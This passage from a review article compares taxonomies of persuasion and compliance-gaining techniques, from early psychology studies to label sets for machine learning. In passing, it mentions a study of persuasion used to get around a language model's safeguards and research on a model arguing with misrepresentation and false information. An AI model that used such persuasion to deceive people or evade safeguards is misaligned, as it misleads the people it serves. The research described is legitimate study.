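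This is a good argument against using the five factors as categories, but it doesn't show that the sixteen techniques are all one technique. Boster's dimension describes what senders find acceptable. A promise and a compliment may be equally acceptable to the sender but affect the receiver quite differently. The labels were also useful in Boster's analysis, because a message's technique accounted for 55 percent of the variation in average ratings among the 64 messages in the 1977 study.

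Threats fitted less well. Boster points out that threats range from refusing to cook dinner to asking for a divorce. The 1977 team wrote different threats from Marwell and Schmitt's, and its respondents were much more willing to use them, even allowing for that study's generally higher ratings. Messages with the same label can therefore differ greatly in harshness.

People may also not do what they say they would. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* (1988) compared three ways of analysing such questionnaires: by single message, by groups from factor analysis and by one overall total. Two of the three showed no correspondence with the messages people actually used.

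### Starting from people's own messages

Respondents to a questionnaire can rate only the tactics its designers thought of. Marwell and Schmitt's list does not include asking, which must be one of the most common ways of getting anything. It also has no technique for pointing out that something is scarce or that most other people are doing what is asked. Boster notes that researchers had written a suitable message for every technique in 11 new situations, and he took this as evidence that the list applies widely. This shows that each technique suits many settings, but not that the list covers everything people say. To test coverage, researchers have to start with people's messages and see which ones match no technique on the list.

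In *A multidimensional scaling of three sets of compliance-gaining strategies*, participants devised strategies for three situations and sorted them into groups. The four main groups were direct and rational appeals, manipulation, exchange and threat. Claims to expertise formed another group, but only in a negotiation. Multidimensional scaling places items on a kind of map, with those judged similar close together, so that researchers can look for the properties that separate them. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) looked for such properties in messages that participants had written. It argued that a list derived from people's messages is more valid and reliable than one deduced from theory.

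Induction clearly covers more tactics, since people who answer freely can include a plain request. But their answers depend on the situations researchers give them, as the expertise claims show, and someone still has to decide which answers count as the same tactic.

The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues had to make many such decisions in *Tactics of Manipulation* (Buss, Gomes and colleagues, 1987). They asked 67 students what they did to get a romantic partner to do something or stop doing it. (They use "manipulation" for any intentional influence, without implying bad intent.) Three judges sorted the answers, and the team kept the five categories that all three had identified. The judges then picked the best examples of each, which left 35 acts, including "I whine until she does it".

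Next, 118 people in 59 dating couples rated how likely they and their partners were to do each of these things. Factor analysis produced six tactics: charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, regression (sulking and pouting) and debasement (humbling oneself). The judges had classed silent treatment as regression, but the factor analysis separated the two. A possible seventh tactic, reciprocity (giving a small gift or giving something up), appeared in only one of four analyses, and the team dropped it.

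Reciprocity reappeared as a tactic in *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), which covered friends and parents as well as partners. The study found twelve tactics: the original six plus reciprocity, monetary reward, appeals to responsibility, making the task seem pleasant, comparison with other people, and "hardball", a mixture of threats, lies and violence. The number of factors depends partly on which acts researchers include, because a tactic represented by only one or two acts is unlikely to form a stable factor.

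The earlier results may also reflect what Boster described as a general willingness to use tactics. When Buss and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each person's tendency to give high or low scores overall, no clear factors emerged. Even yelling and cursing no longer consistently grouped together. Unlike the original ratings, the adjusted scores measure which tactics a person favours over others, but that seems to be the relevant measure for a list of distinct tactics.

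The list of tactics also changes with the goal. *Hierarchy Negotiation* (Kyl-Heku and Buss, 1996) studied how people gain or keep status and identified 26 tactics in five groups, one of which was industriousness. Working hard may win someone a promotion, but it isn't a message, so a researcher classifying text would have to leave it out.

### From 820 strategies to 64

By 1994, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole had found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64, according to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a page on the website Changing Minds. Much of the field's apparent growth evidently came from researchers renaming familiar tactics.

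Kellermann and Cole used their combined list of 64 strategies to criticise the earlier lists, and did not present it as final. In their article, subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion", they objected that researchers had defined strategies loosely, allowed them to overlap and left out strategies that others had already described. They proposed that researchers stop sorting messages into strategies and describe the messages' features instead.

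Marwell and Schmitt's list has some of these faults. Boster imagines a father telling his son that the son's friends would be proud of him if he did well in maths. This is positive esteem, but it could also be positive expertise, because it describes a good consequence of studying. The definitions also cover different aspects of an exchange. Debt refers to past favours, liking to the sender's manner, and moral appeal to the judgement that refusing would be wrong. A friendly sender who mentions an old favour and says that refusing would be wrong is using all three, so an annotator allowed only one label has no good way to choose.

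A researcher who classified features would record these separately. Two features are enough for the eight techniques in the table: whether the consequence is good or bad, and who or what brings it about. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) takes a similar approach to appeals based on consequences, arguing that one simple contrast in argument structure underlies many kinds of message that researchers had treated as different.

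A related objection is that a single label cannot describe a whole message. The communication researchers Barbara O'Keefe and Bruce Lambert (1993), in *Managing the Flow of Ideas*, divided messages into units of roughly one clause and grouped units that expressed the same idea. In one study, Lambert analysed 320 messages to an imaginary friend who kept breaking dates. He found 72 different ideas in the messages, and these tended only weakly to occur together.

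In another study, pharmacy students wrote 85 messages for an imaginary patient. The ideas fell into 11 themes, and only seven of the 55 possible pairs of themes were significantly correlated, none strongly. If people chose one strategy and then put it into words, certain ideas should regularly appear together. O'Keefe and Lambert conclude that people assemble messages from separate thoughts. Only three of the themes significantly influenced how effective the messages seemed, so a label for the whole message could easily miss the ideas that influenced its perceived effectiveness.

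Defenders of long lists can accept much of this criticism. An annotator can label each sentence separately, as with the charity's text message, where three sentences use three different techniques. She can also give one sentence two labels. Researchers can reduce overlap by merging techniques, as Kellermann and Cole did. Long lists also preserve detail. A researcher who has marked pre-giving and debt separately can later combine them under reciprocity, but one who marked only reciprocity would have to reread every message to tell them apart.

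Describing features doesn't solve the problem of coverage either, because someone still has to decide which features to record. Named techniques are also convenient for people who write or study messages for a living. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators* selects seven of Kellermann's strategies to suit its question, including "Equity" and "Bargaining", and compares their use in litigation and negotiation. Computing researchers have continued to list techniques, with 41 in one list and 58 in another.

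Long lists of tactics are harder to defend as explanations of why a technique works. For example, positive esteem and positive self-feeling have similar definitions, but that isn't evidence that they affect people in the same way. Researchers can add a new tactic to a list, but they can't use the list to predict whether the tactic will work.

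## Grouping techniques by the psychological process

Researchers who classify techniques by psychological process group two techniques together only if they work the same way in the receiver's mind. In *The Psychology of Social Influence*, Sammut and Bauer compare existing research to a "butterfly collection", with many findings and no theory to connect them. A theory of how a technique works should also predict when it will fail.

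Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, which Dolinski groups by the order of their requests, show why grouping by psychological process is useful. Cialdini and Goldstein report that door-in-the-face stops working if a different person makes the second request, and works less well after a long delay. Foot-in-the-door still worked in the billboard experiment with a different requester and a long delay, and it is especially likely to backfire when the same person makes both requests in quick succession. This pattern fits Cialdini's explanations that door-in-the-face works because people owe a concession only to the person who made one, while foot-in-the-door changes how people see themselves, which can affect their answer to anyone's later request. The order of the requests alone would not predict this difference.

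### Careful thought and simple cues

The best-known process theory is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message. People who are willing and able to think about the arguments take the "central route", and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. People who are distracted or uninterested take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

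*Resistance and Persuasion* (Knowles and Linn, 2004) describes a 1976 experiment that the model explains well. Students listened to a message about university tuition while watching for flashing lights. The distraction made a poor message more persuasive and a good message less so. The lights seem to have interrupted the students' thoughts about the message, which would mostly have been objections to the poor version and agreement with the good one. If the lights had only stopped students from hearing the message, both versions should have become less persuasive. The model also fits the mock-jury experiment, in which credentials made a scientist more persuasive only when jurors could hardly follow his testimony.

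Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar division. Systematic processing means examining the arguments, and heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "if most people agree, it's probably true". In the model, people can do both at once, and they stop when they feel confident enough for their purpose. A shopper may take a friend's word about a biscuit but read several reviews before she buys a car. If the reviews are hard to interpret, a friend's opinion of the car may affect how she reads them.

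In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued that reasons and evidence persuade people in the same way as endorsements, crowds and compliments. If they are right, the models above don't justify sorting techniques into two categories along that line. In both cases, a person draws a conclusion from evidence using an if-then rule. Someone who hears that a professor supports a tuition rise can reason that if a professor supports it, it is probably wise. Someone who hears that the rise will pay for better laboratories can reason that if it does, it is worth the money.

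Kruglanski and Thompson attributed the apparent difference to how researchers had designed their experiments. The cues were usually short and simple, while the arguments were long and came later, so only people who cared about the subject bothered with the arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about a speaker long and complicated, it too had more influence on people who cared about the subject.

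Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model replied that its two routes differ in how much people think, and that people can think hard about a speaker's credentials as well as about an argument. For example, shiny hair in a shampoo advertisement may be a pleasant cue to a viewer who is half watching, but evidence about the shampoo to one who is paying attention. This is a good defence, but it means that nobody can assign a message to a route just by checking whether it contains an argument.

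### Three goals behind compliance

Cialdini and Goldstein group techniques by what the receiver is trying to achieve. In their 2004 review they name three goals, and most of the familiar principles fall under one of them:

| Receiver's goal | Principles | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: to understand the situation and respond well | Authority, social proof | That's-not-all, disrupt-then-reframe |
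| Affiliation: to build and keep relationships | Liking, reciprocity | Door-in-the-face, flattery |
| A positive self-concept: to think well of oneself | Consistency | Foot-in-the-door, low-ball |

This explains why some principles resemble each other. For example, repaying a favour and helping a friend both keep a relationship going, though people may also repay someone they dislike. The goals also suggest where a technique should be weaker. In a comparison of the United States and Poland, the wish to be consistent with earlier answers had more influence on Americans' decisions to comply than on Poles', largely because more of the Americans thought of themselves in individual terms.

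The review has no heading for scarcity. A customer who treats rarity as a clue to quality could be pursuing accuracy, but one who resents losing the chance to buy isn't obviously pursuing any of the three goals.

The goals also overlap. Cialdini and Goldstein write that accuracy and affiliation serve the wish to think well of oneself. They suggest that people may comply with someone who flatters them because they like the flatterer, enjoy believing the praise, or feel they owe something in return. Nobody had tested the last explanation when they wrote.

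Their distinction between two kinds of social norm is more useful to an annotator, because a message's wording often shows which kind it uses. A descriptive norm is what people typically do, as in "Two thousand of your neighbours have already given." An injunctive norm is what people typically approve or disapprove of, as in "Your neighbours think everyone should give." Marwell and Schmitt's list includes only approval, in the techniques they call positive and negative esteem, whereas "social proof" strictly refers to descriptive norms.

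The two norms can conflict. A park poster with the message that everyone litters may express disapproval, but it also implies that littering is normal. Norms also affect behavior only when people are thinking about them. In one study, people's own standards about litter predicted whether they littered only when the researchers had led them to focus on themselves. An annotator who finds a norm in the last line of a long letter can't assume that the reader will notice it.

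The charity's sentence about the neighbours could work through accuracy (the wish to be right) or affiliation (the wish for approval), so we can't assume that descriptive norms always work through accuracy and injunctive norms through affiliation. Psychologists have separated the two motives since 1955, calling them informational and normative influence, but Cialdini and Goldstein admit that experimenters often struggle to tell them apart.

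Authority can be divided in a similar way. In 1959 John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of social power: the ability to reward, the ability to punish, a legitimate position, being someone others identify with, and expertise. Cialdini and Goldstein focus on the difference between expertise and rank. A patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor probably knows best, while a soldier obeys an officer because of the officer's position. Later researchers called tactics that draw on expertise "soft" and those that draw on rank "harsh". Employees whose supervisors mainly use soft tactics tend to be more satisfied with their jobs, though supervisors may also have less reason to be harsh with satisfied employees.

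A single authority label covers both expertise and the right to give orders, and some famous experiments also combine the two. The man who telephoned the nurses in 1966 claimed to be a doctor, so he seemed both to know more than they did and to have the right to give them orders. Critics make the same point about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a scientist told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Because the scientist had both kinds of authority, the experiments are an uncertain guide to how people obey officials who have only a position of command.

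### Four explanations of "that's not all"

The that's-not-all technique, in which a seller improves an offer before the customer can answer, shows how hard it can be to assign a technique to a process. *Increasing Compliance by Improving the Deal* (Burger, 1986) reports seven experiments on it with 426 people. The first, as described by the psychology blog Behaviour Change (2015), took place at a bake sale where cupcakes had no marked prices. Half of the 60 people who asked were told that a cupcake and two cookies cost 75 cents. The others were told that the cupcake cost 75 cents and, a moment later, that the price included the cookies. According to Dolinski, 40 percent of the first group bought and 73 percent of the second. Lowering the price from $1 to 75 cents worked about as well, with 73 percent buying, compared with 44 percent of people who heard only the lower price.

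Reciprocity is an obvious explanation for why a price cut leads customers to buy, and the only one given in a textbook table, Macmillan's *Four Compliance Techniques*. The seller gives something up, so the customer feels she should buy. Burger tested this by changing the reason for the price cut. When the seller said he wanted to finish for the day, 85 percent of customers bought. When the cut corrected a misunderstanding about the price, 70 percent did, compared with 50 percent of those who heard only the final price. In door-to-door candle sales, the corresponding figures were 57, 37 and 14 percent.

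These results suggest that a concession helps but isn't necessary, since correcting a mistake is hardly a favour. The extra effect of the concession is also open to doubt. Dolinski points out that customers in the candle experiment's mistake condition learned that the $3 price belonged to other candles. They weren't getting a reduction, so they differed from the other group in more than the seller's generosity. Ian Brennan and Kenneth Bahn objected that a customer may think a seller who wants to close his stall is acting in his own interest.

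Burger's other explanation was that the first price changes the anchor point, the figure against which customers judge the final price. Miller and colleagues (1976) had already treated contrast and reciprocity as competing explanations of door-in-the-face. In Burger's test, people told that cookies cost $1 named a higher fair price than people told 75 cents. This shows that a first price can change what people think is reasonable, but not that the change makes them buy.

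In another experiment, a seller asked $1 for cookies and mentioned that they used to cost $1.25. He sold no more cookies than a seller who simply asked for $1, although the that's-not-all technique again increased sales. Burger concluded that customers were not just responding to a bargain. Dolinski takes the same result as evidence that an anchor alone does not increase sales. Mentioning a higher price wasn't enough in this experiment, but an old price may be a weaker anchor than one the customer has just considered paying.

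Cases where the technique backfires are better evidence for the anchor explanation. *The Effects of Initial Request Size on Compliance* (Burger et al., 1999) found that people were more likely than a control group to agree when the first request was slightly larger than the final one, but less likely when it was much larger. According to the anchor explanation, a very high first price puts the offer so far outside the range customers would accept that they reject it before the seller can improve it. If customers were repaying a concession, a larger concession should, if anything, have worked better.

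In a 2012 study, Yun-Oh Whang instead concluded that the technique works through reciprocity. In a computer simulation, students said what they would pay for a television and were then offered one at a discount. When the final price was still above a student's own figure, a 15-second delay before the discount appeared raised willingness to buy from 3.92 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. When the final price was below that figure, the delay made no real difference, although Whang thought contrast should help most in that case. But students who saw the lower price were already quite willing to buy, which left the technique less room to help, and nobody in the simulation had to spend any money.

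Carrie Pollock and her colleagues proposed in 1998 that customers respond to the appearance of a bargain without thinking. They borrowed a method from a photocopier experiment in which people let a stranger with five pages jump the queue as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. When the stranger had 20 pages, only a real reason helped. Pollock's team sold small boxes of chocolates for $1 and large ones for $5, sometimes asking for 25 cents more before lowering the price. Starting with the higher price increased the share of customers who bought a small box from 45 to 76 percent but had no significant effect on sales of the large ones. Giving customers an empty reason to buy, such as that the chocolates were made of chocolate, also increased sales of only the small boxes.

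The effect of the empty reason is good evidence that customers gave little thought to a $1 purchase. It is weaker evidence that mindlessness explains the that's-not-all technique, because the discount was 25 cents on both box sizes, a fifth of $1.25 but less than a twentieth of $5.25. The anchor explanation therefore also predicts a smaller effect on the large boxes. Cialdini and Goldstein add that the experiment did not test the two explanations against each other, and that mindlessness alone would not predict the backfire that Burger's team found.

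Other researchers treat the technique as a form of disrupt-then-reframe, in which something odd interrupts the receiver's resistance and a reason to agree follows at once. Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles sold charity note cards door to door by saying, "They're three hundred pennies… that's three dollars. It's a bargain." In their second experiment, 70 percent of households bought cards after this pitch, compared with 25 percent when the seller just gave the price normally, 30 percent when he gave the normal price and called it a bargain, and 35 percent when he gave the price in pennies without calling it a bargain. In another experiment, calling the cards a bargain before giving the price in pennies sold no more than the normal pitch.

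These customers got neither a concession nor a lower price, so interruption can increase sales without reciprocity or a price anchor. Knowles and Linn also obtained the effect by calling cupcakes "halfcakes", so a simple comparison between 300 and 3 can't explain it. In a later study, they showed people a toothpaste commercial and asked them to press a key when a light flashed. Viewers took longer to respond just after the word "mouthpaste" (1,059 milliseconds) than after "toothpaste" (896), apparently because the odd word had caught their attention. These results support disrupt-then-reframe, but they don't show that a sudden price cut interrupts people in the same way.

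Researchers still have not settled the question. *Is That All?* (Banas, 2005) tested four explanations in two studies, one of telemarketing and one of television commercials. Contrast between the two offers fitted the compliance results best, though expecting to feel guilty also made the technique more effective. *The "That's-Not-All" Compliance-Gaining Technique* (Lee, Moon and Feeley, 2019) combined 18 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.16 between using the technique and getting agreement. This is roughly the difference between 42 and 58 percent of people agreeing, about half the gap in Burger's first experiment. The technique worked when the request was to buy something, when the final price was low and when the concession was not too large.

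Lee and colleagues favour mindlessness and hedonic editing as the explanation. Hedonic editing is the idea that people mentally separate or combine gains and losses in whatever way feels best. For example, a customer might enjoy two free cookies as a separate gain rather than as part of what she paid for. However, success with cheap goods and modest discounts could also be expected if anchoring were responsible, so these conditions do not show which process is at work.

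### What a text cannot show

The experiments on that's-not-all show that the timing of an offer can increase sales and that reciprocity is probably not the whole explanation. They don't justify putting the technique in a single process category. Cialdini and Goldstein discuss it under accuracy, Macmillan's table lists it under reciprocity, and a 2025 machine-learning taxonomy lists it under consistency. Dolinski calls it perhaps the best example of a technique that makes an offer more attractive, while Knowles and Linn describe the high first price as a way of lowering resistance.

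More than one of these explanations may be right, because different customers can respond to the same words for different reasons. In an experiment by Frank Kardes and his colleagues, students heard a disrupt-then-reframe invitation to join an interest group for €3. Among those with an above-average desire for definite answers, 43 percent paid, compared with 17 percent of the others, a difference that a transcript of the invitation would not show.

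A person's response to a message can also depend on the messages that came before it. Knowles and Linn describe an experiment in which 87 people rated a political advertisement either before or after six others. When the advertisement came last, people who were not very sceptical about political advertising liked the candidate more, apparently because criticising the other advertisements had worn down their resistance, while highly sceptical people liked the candidate much less. The researchers found this pattern only after dividing the participants by scepticism, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result is another reason to doubt that a message has one fixed effect on resistance.

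Critics of process categories can therefore argue that nobody can apply them without testing a receiver, and testing receivers doesn't always help. Foot-in-the-door is the best example. Gorassini and Olson did not find that seeing oneself as helpful explained compliance, but Burger and Caldwell, who used more sensitive measures, found that one aspect of it did. In an experiment by Dolinski, people who had done a small favour rated themselves as more submissive but no more altruistic. Psychologists who question receivers directly can't agree on what changed in their minds, so an annotator with only a transcript is unlikely to be able to tell.

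Process theorists can reply that they never meant their categories for annotators. Guided by their theories, researchers varied the person asking, the delay, the size of the discount and the receiver's attention, and often found when a technique would fail. An annotator can record some of these details without guessing at anyone's thoughts, for example that the seller spoke before the customer replied, that the final price was $1 and that the discount was 25 cents. Experiments can then test whether the technique works through a feeling of debt, anchoring, inattention or surprise.

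## Label sets built for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually want to find persuasion techniques in far more text than people could read. They ask annotators to mark a sample, train or instruct a model to do the same, and have the model label the rest. For this to work well, annotators must be able to apply the taxonomy to the data, and a model must be able to learn it. The taxonomy doesn't have to explain why a technique works, and it can leave out techniques that don't appear in the data.

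These aims affect which techniques researchers keep. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling SITT*, chose techniques partly by how well language models could detect them in text. Other teams merge two techniques when both are rare, because a model trained on only a few examples of a technique is unlikely to recognise new ones. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that computing taxonomies remain highly dependent on context and that the field has no unified one. Labels for loan requests and labels for newspaper propaganda arguably should differ, because they serve different purposes. However, a shared label such as "reciprocity" does not by itself make results from two label sets comparable.

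### Requests for donations, loans and pizza

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. One person in each pair had to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The researchers collected 1,017 conversations and annotated 300, as groundwork for a chatbot that would adapt its appeals to each user.

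The labels came from theories of persuasion and from ten of the conversations. Four research assistants tried them out, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. The final set has seven appeals: logic, emotion, credibility, foot-in-the-door, "self-modeling" (the persuader says she will donate too), personal story and donation information (practical details of how to give). It also has three kinds of question, which ask whether the other person knows the charity, what they think of it, and about their own life, such as whether they have children. Credibility appeals were the most common, accounting for 779 of the 2,576 sentences given one of the ten labels.

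The label set fits its data closely. "Donation information" covers sentences explaining, for instance, that the research team will pass the money on, and Bozdag and colleagues point out that this label is specific to the task. Wang and colleagues included it because clear instructions can make people more confident that they are able to act, but it would be of little use to someone studying car sales. The conversations are also not quite a natural sample of persuasion, because the persuaders had read tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences.

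When annotators label one sentence at a time, they can apply a technique's name to sentences that don't use it, as with foot-in-the-door. Wang and colleagues define this technique in the usual way, as a small request followed by a larger one, but one of their two example sentences says that a donation of just $1 a day can feed a child for a month. In their sample conversation, the sentence with this label says that a small amount of money can mean a lot in poor countries, and it comes near the end, after the persuader has asked for a donation. Both sentences make a small gift seem worthwhile, which is closer to the "even a penny will help" technique. A researcher who used the corpus to study foot-in-the-door could therefore be studying a different technique.

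Chen and Yang (2021) wanted labels that would work on more than one website. In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, they condensed the labels of earlier computing studies into eight: commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity, scarcity, credibility, evidence and impact. Their data were about 108,000 requests from Kiva, where people lend money without interest, and from two Reddit forums, one where people ask strangers for a free pizza and one where they ask to borrow money.

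Annotators labelled only about 15,700 sentences, so Chen and Yang also trained their model on the outcome of each request, such as whether the writer got the pizza. If certain strategies make a request more likely to succeed, its outcome contains some information about which strategies its sentences use. Outcomes are much easier to collect than sentence labels because the websites already record them.

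Chen and Yang grouped their labels using the elaboration likelihood model and Chaiken's work on how people process messages. They classed commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity as simple cues, and credibility, evidence and impact as things readers have to evaluate. Credibility is an odd fit for the second group, because a speaker's credentials are a standard example of a simple cue. This hardly affects their machine learning model, which predicts the individual labels and not the two groups, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the model's output as evidence of how carefully readers were thinking.

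Chen and Yang also reduced the eight labels by merging rare ones into "Other". The merged labels varied by website because different strategies were rare on each. In the borrowing posts they merged commitment, scarcity and emotion, although one of their examples of scarcity, "Need this loan urgently", comes from those posts. Merging is a sensible way to train a classifier on limited data. But a model trained on the borrowing posts can't identify scarcity separately, so its results can't be used to test whether people who want loans use scarcity more than people who want pizza.

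### Propaganda and the text-only rule

To detect propaganda in the news, Giovanni Da San Martino and his colleagues compiled 18 techniques from older work on propaganda and logical fallacies for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). Earlier writers had not agreed on a list. According to *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a report on a competition to build propaganda detectors, one author counted seven techniques in 1939 and another at least 24 in 2000, while Wikipedia's article listed 67.

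The compilers kept only techniques that occur in news articles and that a reader can judge from the article alone. This rule avoids a problem that came up with the charity's text message. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which describes an earlier competition with the same 18 labels, defines "bandwagon" as trying to persuade people to do something because "everyone else is taking the same action". An annotator can apply that definition without finding out what everyone else is doing. But the rule also excludes any technique that a reader could spot only by comparing several sources.

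The annotators also had a flowchart of questions that separated logical fallacies from appeals to emotion and led step by step to a technique. They were instructed to mark the smallest stretch of text that contained the technique and to stay detached from the article's subject. Few psychologists would design a theory as a flowchart, but it gives two annotators a good chance of reaching the same label by the same steps.

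For the 2020 competition, the organisers reduced the list to 14 after the annotation by merging similar techniques that had turned out to be very rare. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), which reuses the shorter list, describes one label that combines whataboutism, straw man and red herring, and another that combines bandwagon with "reductio ad Hitlerum". It explains that the techniques in the second label persuade in similar ways. Both use other people's behaviour as a reason, but bandwagon recommends an action because many people take it, while reductio ad Hitlerum condemns an idea because hated people hold it. The merged label therefore doesn't show how often journalists used bandwagon.

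The next major version, for a competition in 2023 called SemEval-2023, has 23 techniques in six groups. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* lists them all:

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Flag waving, appeal to authority, appeal to popularity, appeal to values, appeal to fear or prejudice |
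| Distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma, consequential oversimplification |
| Call | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Some of these labels overlap with Cialdini's principles. "Appeal to popularity" is close to social proof, and "appeal to authority" shares its name with his principle of authority. No label covers reciprocity or liking. Newspaper columnists may exaggerate or call politicians names, but they rarely have favours to offer their readers, so the omission does little harm in a study of news. It would be more serious in a study of salespeople or chatbots.

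### Longer lists for use with language models

Language models made longer lists practical because researchers can now put dozens of definitions in a model's instructions instead of collecting hundreds of examples of each technique. A 2024 study of how persuasion can get around a language model's safeguards introduced a list of 40 techniques, both ethical and unethical, grouped under 13 strategies. Other researchers have since adapted the list for other purposes.

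*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reprints the definitions with some changes. Its list has 42 entries because the researchers replaced "exploiting weakness" with three narrower techniques. They gave the definitions to one model, which played the prosecutor in games made from old London trials, as suggestions for how to argue. They also gave them to a second model, which looked for the techniques in the arguments.

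They also rewrote some definitions to suit the courtroom. "Misrepresentation" came to mean distorting a real item in the evidence set, and "false information" meant making a claim with no basis in that set. Each game came with a fixed list of evidence, so the second model could check the prosecutor's claims against it. Supplying the facts let these researchers keep techniques that the propaganda researchers had to leave out because they depend on outside facts. This works well for an invented game or a company's own product descriptions, but it is much harder with an ordinary political argument, where nobody can list all the relevant evidence in advance.

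Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and her colleagues built SITT, the Social Influence Technique Taxonomy, to test whether language models could recognise such techniques in conversation. They took most of its 58 techniques from a review of experiments by Dolinski and a co-author, then added four based on Cialdini's principles and one, framing, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Nine expert judges read the definitions, looked for shared mechanisms and sorted the techniques into nine categories: image, context, information, social norms, reciprocity, emotions, liking, authority and consistency.

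The test data contained 746 dialogues. Most came from two existing collections, one of manipulative conversations and one of persuasive ones, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 159 more to illustrate particular techniques. The researchers also had a language model translate the existing dialogues into Polish and instructed it to make the manipulation "much more prominent". This made techniques easier to find, which is useful in a first test, but it also made the dialogues a poor guide to how often, or how openly, people use these techniques in ordinary conversation.

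Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues looked for techniques that apply to text, but several of the techniques they list depend on the situation. "A witness to an interaction" means asking someone for something while a person he wants to impress is watching. In the "birthday effect", the sender asks for something from a person who has enjoyed many kind gestures that day. The request could be worded the same way on any other day, so an annotator would need to be told what had happened earlier. SITT also includes face-to-face meetings and insurance policies that renew automatically.

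SITT's definition of disrupt-then-reframe includes the disruption, which confuses someone so that she is less able to analyse the situation, but omits the reframe, a reason to agree that should follow immediately. In the note-card experiment, far more households bought when the seller gave the price in pennies and then a reason to buy than when the seller gave only the price in pennies. An annotator who followed SITT's definition would give both pitches the same label.

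*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* relabelled the Save the Children conversations using 41 labels instead of ten. The researchers drew on Cialdini's principles, Marwell and Schmitt's techniques, and work on fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation. Three language models each labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, first choosing one of 11 categories and then a strategy within it. The researchers also supplied nine labels for greetings and other ordinary conversation, which the main model, Qwen3:30b, gave to 44 percent of the turns.

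The 41 labels combine older lists and keep their overlaps. They include the names of all five of Marwell and Schmitt's factors, alongside some of the techniques that those factors were meant to summarise. An offer of a reward can therefore fit both "promise" and "rewarding activity", but a model can assign only one label per turn. Qwen3:30b assigned "rewarding activity" 71 times and never assigned "promise", but this doesn't show that the conversations contained no promises.

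Designers of apps and websites that encourage people to exercise, save energy or take their medicine have their own lists of persuasion techniques. These include self-monitoring and social support, which concern what a system does more than how it words a message. Kiemute Oyibo proposed a unified taxonomy for this field in 2024. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues say that inconsistencies among the existing lists prompted such efforts.

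### What happens to reciprocity, scarcity and social proof

The following table shows how each label set classifies three of Cialdini's principles. "None" means the set has no specific label for the principle, so annotators have to ignore it or use a label meant for something else.

| Label set | Reciprocity | Scarcity | Social proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 labels | None | None | None |
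| Chen and Yang, 8 labels | Answering one positive action with another, including promises to repay | The urgency or rarity of the writer's need | None; related labels from earlier work come under credibility |
| SemEval-2023, 23 labels | None | Nearest label is "appeal to time", under "call" | "Appeal to popularity", under "justification" |
| The 2024 list, 40 labels | "Favor"; the label "reciprocity" means adapting to the other person's arguments or style | "Supply scarcity" and "time pressure" | "Social proof" for what most people do or believe; "injunctive norm" for what others expect |
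| Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 58 labels | A category of six techniques, including "give to take" and door-in-the-face | "Unavailability", under context | "Everyone knows it", under social norms |
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, 41 labels | "Reciprocity", "pre-giving" and "debt", all under exchange and incentives | "Scarcity" and "urgency", in a category of their own | "Social proof", under social influence |

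Reciprocity changes the most. Cialdini's version depends on something already received, like Joe's cola. Chen and Yang's definition is compatible with that, but in one of their examples a borrower writes that he will pay 5 percent interest by a certain date. The lender hasn't received anything when she reads this. The interest is the price of the loan, and Marwell and Schmitt would have called the sentence a promise. In another of Chen and Yang's examples, a writer says he will "pay it forward" with his first pay cheque, which would benefit a stranger and not the person who buys the pizza.

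Researchers have labelled a similar case in the Save the Children conversations in two ways. Wang and colleagues give "I will match your donation" as an example of self-modeling, because the persuader announces her own donation. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* gives an almost identical offer as an example of reciprocity, because the offer sets up an exchange. Both labels are understandable, but the persuader hasn't done the other person a favour in either case, and the offer is worth nothing unless the other person donates.

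This matters because, in the postal survey experiment, a cheque in the envelope worked far better than a promised payment. An offer to match a donation may work better than that promise did, since the money goes to a good cause and the persuader shares the cost, but the cheque's success is not evidence for this. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* has a separate label, "pre-giving", for something given in advance, so a researcher could compare gifts with matching offers in the same corpus if the models applied the two labels consistently.

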